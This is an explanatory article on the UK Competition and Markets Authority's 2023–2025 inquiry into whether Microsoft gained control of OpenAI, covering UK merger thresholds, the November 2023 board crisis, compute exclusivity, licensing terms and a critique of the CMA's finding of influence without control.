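# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's Inquiry into the Microsoft–OpenAI Partnership, 2023–2025

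## What was the inquiry about, and what counts as a merger in UK law?

On 5 March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition and consumer regulator, decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but did not control it. Without a change of control there was no merger that the CMA could review, so it closed the case without ruling on whether the companies' ties harm competition. The CMA published its reasons on 15 April 2025 in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the text of the decision without the figures and passages that the companies wanted to keep confidential.

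### The companies and the money

Microsoft sells cloud computing through its Azure service. AI developers train their models on Azure, and other businesses use it to access those models. Microsoft also builds its Copilot chatbots into Windows, Bing and Microsoft 365, and develops some AI models of its own. Its revenue in the 2024 financial year was about $245 billion, compared with roughly $3.5 billion for OpenAI in 2024.

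The name OpenAI can refer to two organisations. OpenAI Nonprofit is a charity founded in 2015 with the stated aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 the charity set up a for-profit company, which is what most people mean by "OpenAI". The company develops the GPT family of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses, and sells services built on them. The charity's board controlled the company throughout the inquiry. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything above that cap was to go to the charity.

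Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA puts the total at $13 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for 2021. In October 2024 Microsoft invested another undisclosed sum in a funding round whose other investors included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. It was OpenAI's largest investor. The accompanying agreements, together known as the partnership, also covered the supply of compute to OpenAI (the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models) and gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology. The 2023 versions gave Microsoft no right to a seat on either body's board.

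### November 2023

At the start of November 2023, the board of OpenAI Nonprofit had six members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, ran OpenAI with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the other three members, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. On the evening of the 19th, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab as a Microsoft subsidiary. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened in a public petition to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Microsoft confirmed on the morning of the 21st that it would hire anyone who wanted to join. That evening, OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return, that Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and that Bret Taylor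 and Larry Summers would join it. The changes took effect on 29 November.

Microsoft had no vote in any of this. But its offer of jobs gave the staff's threat somewhere to go, and within days the board had reversed its decision and agreed to its own overhaul. If Microsoft could bring that about, then perhaps Microsoft, and no longer the charity's board, had the last word on how OpenAI was run. The CMA put it more cautiously. Microsoft's "potentially important role" in Altman's return gave a reasonable chance that an investigation would find increased control, and a reasonable chance that any such increase had harmed competition. That is a low bar, and the CMA needed no more than that to start looking. (It later concluded that Microsoft had been influential in these events without driving them.)

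Microsoft also obtained a non-voting observer seat on the charity's board, which Fortune (2023) dated to November and the CMA to December. The CMA's interest predated Altman's dismissal. In its press notice of 8 December, the CMA (2023) wrote that it had already been monitoring partnerships that might weaken competition in foundation models.

### The three conditions

According to CMA guidance, telling the regulator about a merger is generally voluntary in the UK, so companies can go ahead with a deal without asking permission. The CMA can still open a case on its own initiative, as it did here. Before it can judge a deal's effect on competition, it must establish that there is a "relevant merger situation", the legal term for a deal it has the power to review. Besides takeovers, the term can cover minority shareholdings and, in some circumstances, commercial contracts. To qualify, a deal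 must meet three conditions.

The first is that two enterprises cease to be distinct, which happens when they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise here means all or part of the activities of a business. UK law recognises three levels of control.

Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to materially influence a company's policy. Policy means the company's behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction and how it sets and pursues its commercial aims. The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), guidance revised some months after the decision, describes where such influence usually comes from. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can generally block special resolutions, which companies often need for major decisions. Board seats can also confer influence, and a contract can do so if it makes one company so dependent on the other that the other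 can sway its strategic decisions. The ability to influence policy is enough, even if the investor has never used it.

De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without holding a legal majority. Typically, a shareholder has less than half of the votes but more than half of those cast at meetings, because other shareholders stay away. The guidance also covers less obvious cases, such as an investor whose expertise leads the company to follow its advice more than its shareholding would warrant. Legal control, the highest level, generally means holding more than 50% of the voting rights.

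The case depended on the difference between influencing a company's policy and determining it. An investor that can veto a plan has influence, whereas one with de facto control can decide what the plan is. The CMA accepted that there is no "bright line" between facts that indicate influence and facts that indicate control, and that it has to look at the commercial reality of the whole relationship. How it assesses the two may change, as Global Legal Post lists the evaluation of both levels among reforms confirmed in May 2026, with legislation expected to follow.

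A rise from one level of control to the next can itself count as a merger. If Company A buys into Company B in stages, the CMA can in principle review it three times: when A gains material influence, when it gains de facto control and when it gains a controlling interest. A fall in A's control creates no new merger for A, and neither does an increase in material influence that falls short of de facto control. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the time for reviewing that step had run out, so the CMA could look only for a move up to de facto control.

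The second condition concerns size, and its thresholds changed during the inquiry. The *Enterprise Act 2002* (2002), as it stood in October 2023, set the turnover threshold at £70 million. *Part 3 Mergers* of the Act, as amended from 1 January 2025, raises that figure and adds a new test. A deal has to pass only one of the tests in its column.

| Test | Completed before 1 January 2025 | Completed on or after 1 January 2025 |
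|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | Target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million |
| Share of supply | The two enterprises together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK | The same, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million |
| Hybrid | None | One enterprise has at least a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK |

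The thresholds in the right-hand column were in force when the CMA decided the case, but they would probably not have applied. Under the transitional rules in the CMA's *Mergers guidance on jurisdiction and procedure* (2025), deals completed before 1 January 2025 stay under the old thresholds, so a change of control in November 2023 would have faced the £70 million test. OpenAI's UK revenue is redacted in the decision, so outsiders cannot check whether it would have met that test. The share-of-supply test might have been easier to meet, because the CMA has wide freedom to choose which good or service to measure and whether to measure it by value, quantity, capacity or something else. The deal must also increase the share. A deal can meet this requirement even if the investor already had influence over the target, because the CMA's guidance treats a rise in the level of control as if the investor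 were bringing the target under its control for the first time.

The third condition is a time limit. Under section 24 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation. This period starts at completion or, if later, when the material facts become public or reach the CMA. Counting from 29 November 2023, it would have ended in late March 2024, almost a year before the inquiry formally began. That count is not conclusive, because the period can be extended in some circumstances and starts later if material facts stay hidden. But it suggests that timing could have become a serious dispute if the CMA had found control. Because the first condition was not met, the CMA did not decide whether the thresholds or the time limit were satisfied.

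### What the CMA feared

If the partnership had met all three conditions, the CMA would then have considered whether Microsoft's increased control had caused, or could be expected to cause, a substantial lessening of competition in the UK. The main worry was that Microsoft could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which were widely regarded as the best available. Cloud providers offer foundation models through their own platforms. If Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models off rival platforms, businesses that wanted those models might move to Azure even if they preferred another provider's cloud. The same worry applied to productivity software, where Microsoft was already strong. Competitors to Microsoft 365 would need a model as good as the one behind Copilot to offer a comparable assistant.

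The concern about cloud services was partly a forecast. In a separate investigation of the cloud market, the CMA had provisionally found in January 2025 that access to foundation models did not yet strongly influence which provider customers chose, and that its future importance was uncertain. The concern about productivity software was more immediate, since Microsoft was already rapidly adding Copilot to its products.

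The CMA was also concerned about OpenAI's role as a buyer. Training and running foundation models takes accelerated compute, which is cloud capacity built on AI chips, and the CMA thought OpenAI could become an important customer in that emerging market. The law firm Macfarlanes, in its analysis *Open and shut?*, interprets this as a theory of customer foreclosure, in which rival suppliers would have one less big customer if Microsoft held on to OpenAI's business. The CMA provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google already had strong positions in accelerated compute, so the harm would presumably have fallen hardest on smaller suppliers trying to grow.

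The CMA also noted that the two companies compete directly in developing and distributing foundation models and in offering chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would have less reason to let the two chatbots compete for the same customers.

The CMA also recognised that such partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster and more widely. It never had to weigh these benefits against the competition concerns, because it found that it lacked jurisdiction. It added that this "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership.

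### Fifteen months, or one day

The inquiry became public on 8 December 2023, when the CMA invited comments from anyone with an interest in the partnership. The invitation closed on 3 January 2024. The next entry on the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), is "Launch of merger inquiry" on 4 March 2025, fourteen months later. The decision followed on 5 March and the full text on 15 April. In the decision, however, the CMA writes that it opened its investigation on 8 December 2023.

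Both dates are right, because a UK merger case has an informal stage before the formal one. The formal first phase can last up to 40 working days. If the companies have not notified the CMA of the deal themselves, that period starts, under section 34ZA of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, on the first working day after the CMA tells them it has enough information to begin. The CMA gave that notice on 4 March 2025, so the formal phase began on 5 March, and the CMA decided the case that day.

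Everything before that was "pre-notification", to which the 40-day limit does not apply. The CMA had warned in December 2023 that this stage "can take a number of months". In practice, the CMA carried out its investigation during this stage, sending the companies an enquiry letter and a series of formal demands for information, and reading their internal documents. OpenAI replied to those demands between December 2023 and October 2024, and Microsoft made a further submission as late as 13 January 2025. The CMA must already have known its answer when it started the 40-day period. The brief formal stage still had a purpose because, according to the CMA, companies can get a binding decision only through a formal investigation.

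A first-phase case can lead to a second phase, in which members of an independent panel investigate in depth and decide whether harm to competition is more likely than not. The Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry did not reach that phase. Its long informal stage had a large effect on the outcome because the partnership kept changing while the CMA examined it. Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for the supply of compute on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, and the CMA judged the partnership as it stood after that change.

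## What did the evidence show about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI?

One company can dominate another without a contractual right to do so. The CMA therefore examined how Microsoft and OpenAI had dealt with each other in practice, as well as their agreements. It read internal documents about November 2023 and, before that, about how the companies had negotiated and applied the 2023 agreements. The volume was probably large, since the reference numbers on the documents it cites run past 600,000 for Microsoft and 5,500 for OpenAI, although such numbers often count pages rather than documents.

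The public text omits much of the detail, including the key facts in several examples. One sentence about the months before the 2023 agreements refers to evidence that "suggests that Microsoft", but the rest is blank. As a result, readers often cannot check whether the evidence supports the CMA's conclusions.

A US lawsuit has since filled some of the gaps. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in August 2024, alleging that its leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose and that Microsoft had helped them. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, put thousands of pages of emails, texts and testimony on the public record in 2026. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of 15 January 2026, published on FindLaw, gives two sums that the CMA left out: Microsoft invested $2 billion in March 2021 and $750 million in late 2024.

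This material is slanted because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case. The trial also did not settle what the material proves, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors therefore never decided whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

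### What the companies told the CMA

In May 2024, Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but denied that its investments, contractual rights, expertise or supply of compute gave it control. The admission carried little risk because it was too late for the CMA to review how Microsoft gained that influence in 2019. The CMA had also decided not to investigate the $10 billion deal after Microsoft sent it a briefing note in February 2023, because it thought that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

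OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft influenced or controlled it. It told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. On 23 September 2024 it gave a very different account, which described Microsoft's position on "five critical inputs". The public text omits the names of the inputs and how OpenAI described Microsoft's hold over them. The CMA called the inputs "potential levers", and OpenAI gave examples of Microsoft using them.

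OpenAI's interests had changed by then. It wanted to restructure, and in October 2024 it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over that plan to gain more influence. The two companies were also changing their compute arrangements. During a merger inquiry, OpenAI had a reason to deny that Microsoft had any hold over it. Once it wanted looser terms from Microsoft, it had a reason to describe that hold as strong. The September account may have been franker, but it also served OpenAI's interests, so the internal documents matter more than either submission.

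### Money and governance

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology grew with each of the three main investments. The table's investment sums, caps on Microsoft's return and 2019 licence terms come from the January 2026 ruling. The later licence terms come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

| Date | Invested | Cap on Microsoft's return | Licence |
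|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | One model, exclusively, for one year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Any model developed during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | All technology developed before or during the agreement, except AGI |

Microsoft's investment gave it few formal powers. Under the 2023 company agreement, investors could vote only on matters related to typical financial protections, while a company wholly owned by the charity ran OpenAI and set its direction. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director to the charity's board, but Microsoft never appointed one, and the 2023 agreements removed the right.

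Microsoft could block major decisions at OpenAI. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the court documents, describes an OpenAI memo of June 2019 on "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change to the company's structure. These needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. A Microsoft executive later testified that the approval right covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This is probably the redacted right that the CMA says gave Microsoft leverage over the conversion, and which it calls "a type of financial investor protection". That description is fair, but an investor that can block a restructuring can also demand concessions in return for its consent.

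The CMA found that, in practice, Microsoft had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position as the largest funder "to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy". The CMA's examples are redacted in the published version, but the court documents describe two episodes that were likely among them. According to GeekWire, $100 million in revenue was the goal people inside OpenAI cited most in 2022. Altman had told employees that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, needed to see that figure before Microsoft invested up to $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he would like OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella answered that sooner was best, and the paid version launched on 1 February. The second episode is weaker evidence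 of pressure, since Altman already wanted to charge because OpenAI was short of capacity.

The CMA also saw limits to this influence, most of which appeared in 2024. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the charity's board in July, after seven months. In October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. If the $750 million in the court ruling was Microsoft's share of that round, other investors supplied almost nine-tenths of it. OpenAI could evidently raise money elsewhere, which made it less dependent on Microsoft.

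The charity's board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, according to the CMA, and Altman was the only executive among them. The CMA thought this might mean closer oversight of decisions. The board's growth is weaker evidence than the fundraising, because a larger board is not necessarily more independent of Microsoft.

### Compute

Microsoft had a more direct hold over OpenAI through computing power. Under the 2023 agreement, which runs to 2030, Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI had to buy them. Microsoft was also the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's other cloud computing, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure. OpenAI could therefore grow only as fast as Microsoft could supply it with computing power. In early 2023, according to GeekWire, ChatGPT was at its capacity limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away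 50 million people who tried to sign up.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its control of compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI, which might weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently. Microsoft had done something, redacted in the public text, that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA also inferred from a Microsoft strategy document of August 2023 that Microsoft was in a position to do something to OpenAI's supply, but the verb is redacted, so it is unclear whether this meant cutting OpenAI off or rationing its supply.

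Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams. According to GeekWire's report of the hearing, he described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Withholding compute from OpenAI would have damaged Microsoft's own products, which made any threat to do so less credible.

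Microsoft loosened the exclusivity in stages. Groza's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* describes an exception Microsoft allowed in June 2024, under which OpenAI could use Azure's AI platform on Oracle's infrastructure. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft announced a broader change that gave it a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first, and could then buy from others whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also granted waivers that let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. The waivers allowed for Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. At the same time, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure.

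Microsoft kept its exclusivity over API workloads, the computing that runs OpenAI's models when other businesses build them into their own products. This exclusivity was closest to the CMA's concerns about the cloud market because it kept those businesses' use of the models on Azure. Microsoft did not let OpenAI offer all its products on other clouds until shortly before the 2026 trial.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the January changes freed OpenAI, because the public text omits what appears to be the API's share of OpenAI's computing and the terms that restrict the right of first refusal in certain contract years. The CMA called these limitations important. It accepted that the changes reduced OpenAI's overall reliance on Microsoft, but still found that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

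### Intellectual property and commercial rights

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was exclusive, meaning that only OpenAI kept the same rights. The main exception was AGI, over which OpenAI retained exclusive rights. Each company could sell products based on the shared technology, subject to restrictions, and each owed the other a share of the revenue. This was an improvement for OpenAI, since the 2019 agreements had made Microsoft alone responsible for commercialising the partnership's output. However, Musk's lawyers state that Microsoft could place up to ten of its employees at OpenAI under the 2021 agreement and up to twenty under the 2023 one.

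The licence also gave Microsoft something to fall back on. Nadella said of OpenAI in a podcast interview that "we are below them, above them and around them", and Musk's lawyer put this to him as a sign of control. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella replied he had been talking about the technology, in which Microsoft would still have had a stake if OpenAI had collapsed. That reading is plausible, and it suggests bargaining power more than control, because an investor that can carry on without its partner has less to lose in a dispute.

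Some of OpenAI's commercial plans needed Microsoft's consent. In March 2024 both companies gave the CMA an account of these provisions, which the public text omits. The internal documents contained "numerous instances" of something that the CMA contrasts with that account, also omitted. Three cases survive in outline:

- In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API instead.
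- In the same period Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. That deal did go ahead, and Microsoft "seems to have been content" with it.
- In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue a project that the CMA does not identify.

The public text does not establish that Microsoft blocked the first or third of these. The Apple deal is also ambiguous. Microsoft cited it as proof of OpenAI's independence, but a deal Microsoft was content with is poor evidence of what OpenAI could have done if Microsoft had objected.

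ChatGPT Enterprise is better evidence of OpenAI's independence. OpenAI launched this version for companies in August 2023, and Microsoft said it directly targeted Microsoft's own business customers. In May 2024 OpenAI announced ChatGPT features for Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. The CMA took both examples from submissions by Microsoft, which wanted to show that it lacked control, but the launches are public.

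### Altman's return and the new board

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events that had prompted the inquiry. It found that the board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. The court record is consistent with these findings. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. In an email two days later, published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Scott attributed the dismissal to growing conflict between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, a board member.

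Microsoft's part in Altman's return is harder to assess. The CMA found that Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and his senior colleagues, and that its direct contact with the board was limited to a very small number of exchanges between one Microsoft executive and one director. On 19 November 2023, Fortune (2023) cited unnamed people who described Nadella as "leading the charge" in talks between the factions. Both accounts could be true if Nadella worked mostly through Altman's side. On 20 November, asked about a board seat, Nadella said Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" (Fortune, 2023).

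The CMA conceded that Altman might not have returned as chief executive without Microsoft's active support. It did not conclude that Microsoft drove his return, because OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition and threatened to resign. But the signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, and court documents show that Microsoft had prepared to hire them. By the evening of 18 November, a day after the dismissal, it had the papers ready to register a new subsidiary on the Monday. It estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion. Sutskever, who had backed the dismissal, testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Some of the pressure that the CMA attributed to the staff therefore depended on Microsoft. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the staff was not what he wanted, but that losing them to competitors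 would have been the worst outcome.

The CMA found that Microsoft was consulted on the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role "was not decisive". The best evidence is a text thread of 21 November 2023 among Altman, Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The names discussed in it became public during the trial. According to GeekWire, Scott responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, with a "strong, strong no". He suggested the investor Bing Gordon but backed off when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board, and Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

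Microsoft's executives also suggested about a dozen possible directors. None of them was among the three Altman eventually proposed: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. But Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024. The CMA counted the arrival of new independent directors, including her, among the limits on Microsoft's influence.

Smith objected to Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as "too risky a proposition". Altman answered that he would accept Summers to save the situation, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Summers got the seat. Microsoft's influence isn't needed to explain Taylor's appointment, since Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, testified that Altman had proposed him before the crisis.

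The texts support the CMA on the narrow point of who decided. Microsoft gave its views through Altman, and Smith's objection to Summers failed. Nadella testified that Altman's side had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Still, "consulted" is a mild word for an exchange in which Altman asked whether a candidate would be acceptable and Nadella answered no. GeekWire called it "something closer to a shadow veto". Perhaps neither Greene nor Gordon would have joined anyway, but Microsoft, which had no vote, used its chance to keep people close to its competitors off the charity's board, which UK merger law still treats as influence rather than control.

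The CMA may have read the same messages. Its statement that Microsoft's role was not decisive is followed by a redacted passage, with a footnote to a Microsoft document. The names in the thread stayed secret for more than a year after the decision.

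## Why did the CMA find influence but not control, and does the reasoning hold?

The CMA's premise was that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Only a later increase to de facto control, the ability to determine OpenAI's policy, could therefore have counted as a merger. The CMA found that Microsoft could pressure OpenAI and had tried to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. But OpenAI had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests when it arranged compute, sought new investors and made deals with third parties. The CMA took this as a sign that Microsoft did not determine OpenAI's policy, and concluded that there had been no change of control and so no merger to review.

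The finding depends heavily on what "determine" means. CMA guidance at the time defined de facto control as the ability to "unilaterally determine" a company's policy. The decision leaves out "unilaterally", but the idea fits its account of November 2023, which stressed that Microsoft did not act alone in pressing for Altman's return. The CMA removed "unilaterally" from its guidance in December 2025. That might make it easier to find control where an investor gets its way with the help of others, though the rest of the definition hardly changed.

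### Four dates

The premise about 2019 mattered as much as any of the evidence.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI and, in the CMA's later view, gained material influence over it. The CMA did not investigate at the time because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. It might not have had the power to act, since a company without UK sales would have struggled to meet the size thresholds. The four-month period for referring the deal to an in-depth investigation would have ended around November 2019.

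On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA its briefing note about the new agreements. ChatGPT had launched two months earlier, so the CMA's reasons for ignoring OpenAI in 2019 no longer applied. But the CMA considered that the agreements did not change Microsoft's level of influence and so created no new merger. If it had thought Microsoft's influence began with these agreements, it would have had until about the start of June to refer them.

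The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved up to de facto control in November 2023. When an investor gains control through a series of events within two years, UK law lets the CMA treat them all as happening on the date of the last one. The CMA could therefore have combined the January 2023 agreements with the events of November, but it could not have included events from 2019.

In March 2025 the CMA found that no such rise had occurred.

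If Microsoft had first gained influence over OpenAI in November 2023, the CMA's finding of a "high degree of material influence" would have been more than enough to meet the first condition for a merger. Because the influence dated from 2019, the same finding gave the CMA no power to act. OpenAI was too small to attract a review in 2019, and by the time it had become important, the CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had gained then.

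The CMA did use the 2019 premise in its September 2024 ruling on Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer. For that analysis, it treated ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products as part of Microsoft's activities because of the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019. The CMA could therefore count that influence against Microsoft in a case about a different company, even though it could no longer review how Microsoft had acquired it.

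The early date suited Microsoft because it could argue that nothing had changed in 2023. It had apparently made the same argument before, using a very different description of the relationship. In January 2024 a group of civil society organisations told the CMA that, as they understood it, Microsoft had argued that its latest investment left an arm's-length relationship unchanged. Their submission, Article 19's *CSOs Submission To CMA on MS OpenAI partnership* (2024), called it "highly unsatisfactory" that no competition authority had investigated the earlier rounds. Four months later Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. Microsoft's lawyers probably saw the advantage of conceding the older date, but this is an inference, and the CMA had already leaned towards 2019 in February 2023.

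The time limit may also have been less rigid than these dates suggest. The law firm Weil describes how the CMA avoided it when examining Google's partnership with the AI developer Anthropic in 2024. The press had widely reported Google's 2023 investments, and the CMA sent its first enquiry letter only in June 2024, after the four months had passed. The CMA relied on an unpublished side letter between the companies, first signed in October 2022 and last updated in August 2024. In the CMA's view, this restarted the four-month period. Weil objects that the side letter seems to have had no bearing on the outcome. If the CMA had found that Microsoft gained control of OpenAI, it might have tried a similar argument, since the agreements between those two companies were also largely secret.

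### Could the CMA rule out control?

The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between influence and control, and it describes each as a spectrum. It placed Microsoft towards the top of the influence spectrum, which makes it hard to be confident that Microsoft did not have control.

The CMA did not need to be confident of control to take the case further. In the first phase, it must refer a deal if it reasonably believes that a merger has happened, or may have happened, and that it has harmed competition, or may have. The CMA interprets "may be the case" as a realistic prospect, which can be well below 50%, and the same standard applies to whether there is a merger at all. A critic could therefore argue that the CMA's doubts about where control begins were a reason to continue.

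The best reply is that some cases are clear even if the boundary between influence and control is blurred. If OpenAI repeatedly went against Microsoft's interests and Microsoft could not stop it, Microsoft had influence but not control, wherever the line falls. The CMA also had to base its belief on facts rather than suspicion. An in-depth investigation might have added little after fifteen months and a large volume of internal documents.

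The decision states the correct test, whether control was a realistic prospect, at the start and end of its assessment. In between, the CMA writes that the evidence "does not go so far as to indicate" that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy, which sounds closer to a test of whether control had been shown. The CMA never explains in the public text why the remaining chance of control was too small to matter. This omission probably made no difference on the facts of March 2025, but it might have a year earlier, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute.

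### Control in March 2025 or control in November 2023?

The CMA found that Microsoft "does not currently exercise de facto control" and that, "therefore, there has not been a change of control". The second statement does not follow from the first, which covers only the present. Microsoft could have gained control in November 2023 and lost it by January 2025, and that would still have involved a change of control. A short period of control is not automatically exempt, because the Enterprise Act sets no minimum duration for a merger.

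The CMA reached its view "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. According to Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI*, the January 2025 change to the compute terms appears to have triggered the decision. Groza, a competition scholar, also notes that the decision "builds heavily" on what happened after 2023. She thinks the CMA was right because Microsoft's influence had gradually declined. That reason supports a finding of no control in 2025, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft had control in 2023.

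The CMA has a partial defence, because it examined the events of November 2023 and found that Microsoft had not driven them. But Microsoft could have gained control gradually. OpenAI's demand for compute grew rapidly while Microsoft remained its only supplier, so OpenAI could have become more dependent on Microsoft without any new agreement. The four months are counted from the date of the merger, and it is hard to say on which day a gradual change would have become one.

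The CMA's decision can also be defended on practical grounds. A finding that Microsoft had once controlled OpenAI would probably have come too late for a reference, unless the CMA could restart the time limit as it had with Anthropic. Even then, Microsoft would no longer have had control, so there would have been little to remedy.

Macfarlanes raises the possibility that the companies changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA's scrutiny may have reduced Microsoft's influence without a formal order. OpenAI's need for more compute could explain the change at least as well, and Microsoft had already allowed the Oracle arrangement in June 2024, reportedly under pressure from its own investors. The CMA secured no binding commitment. It can accept one instead of opening an in-depth investigation, but only when it believes that there is, or may be, a merger that harms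 competition. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore remained free under UK merger law to tighten their terms again, although a later rise to control could have led to a new case.

### Can a controlled company act independently?

A parent company can control a subsidiary and still let it raise outside money, launch competing products or choose its own research, so examples of such independence do not prove a lack of control. The CMA treats unused power as enough for material influence, but when assessing control, it relied heavily on what OpenAI had actually done.

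The CMA's examples also vary in strength. OpenAI could look elsewhere for compute only because Microsoft agreed to change the contract, and Microsoft took part in the funding round that brought in new investors. The third-party deals and rival products are stronger examples, especially ChatGPT Enterprise.

The CMA would presumably reply that these events have to be considered together. A parent company might tolerate one rival product from a subsidiary, but it is harder to explain why a company in full control would let its subsidiary both compete for its customers and negotiate its way out of an exclusive supply contract. Microsoft's consent to the compute changes is ambiguous, because it shows that OpenAI needed permission but also that Microsoft was bargaining with OpenAI rather than giving it instructions.

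A harder version of the objection is that Microsoft might have controlled only the part of OpenAI's business that mattered most to competition. The obvious candidate is the API business, where Microsoft kept its exclusivity. The CMA would answer that control concerns a company's policy as a whole, so power over particular plans is only influence, however important the plans.

There may be a way round this, because part of a business can count as an enterprise. Someone could argue that OpenAI's API business was a separate enterprise and that Microsoft controlled it. The CMA treated OpenAI as a single enterprise and did not discuss the point. The argument would face difficulties, since a company can decide where a service runs without deciding what it offers or what it costs. Still, it would have brought the legal question closer to the CMA's concern about the cloud market.

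Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the CMA's conclusion, and it says companies under review should point to tangible examples of the smaller company acting independently. That advice is sound, but it also gives an investor a reason to tolerate a few visible disagreements while an inquiry is open. The CMA can best guard against this by comparing the companies' claims with their internal documents, as it did here.

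The decision has since become a precedent, mostly on influence. In its December 2025 guidance, the CMA cites the case to show how funding, exclusive supply and consent rights can give an investor material influence. It adds that an investor can use such influence to align a company's commercial policy with its own objectives, much as the CMA had found Microsoft trying to do. The guidance also lists the factors the CMA considered in assessing control, but says little about how much would have been enough to establish it.

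### Did politics change the result?

In *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024), published that January, long before the decision, the digital rights group Foxglove called the deal "heavily lawyered" and built to avoid looking like a buyout. When the CMA closed the case, Foxglove said the regulator had been "defanged".

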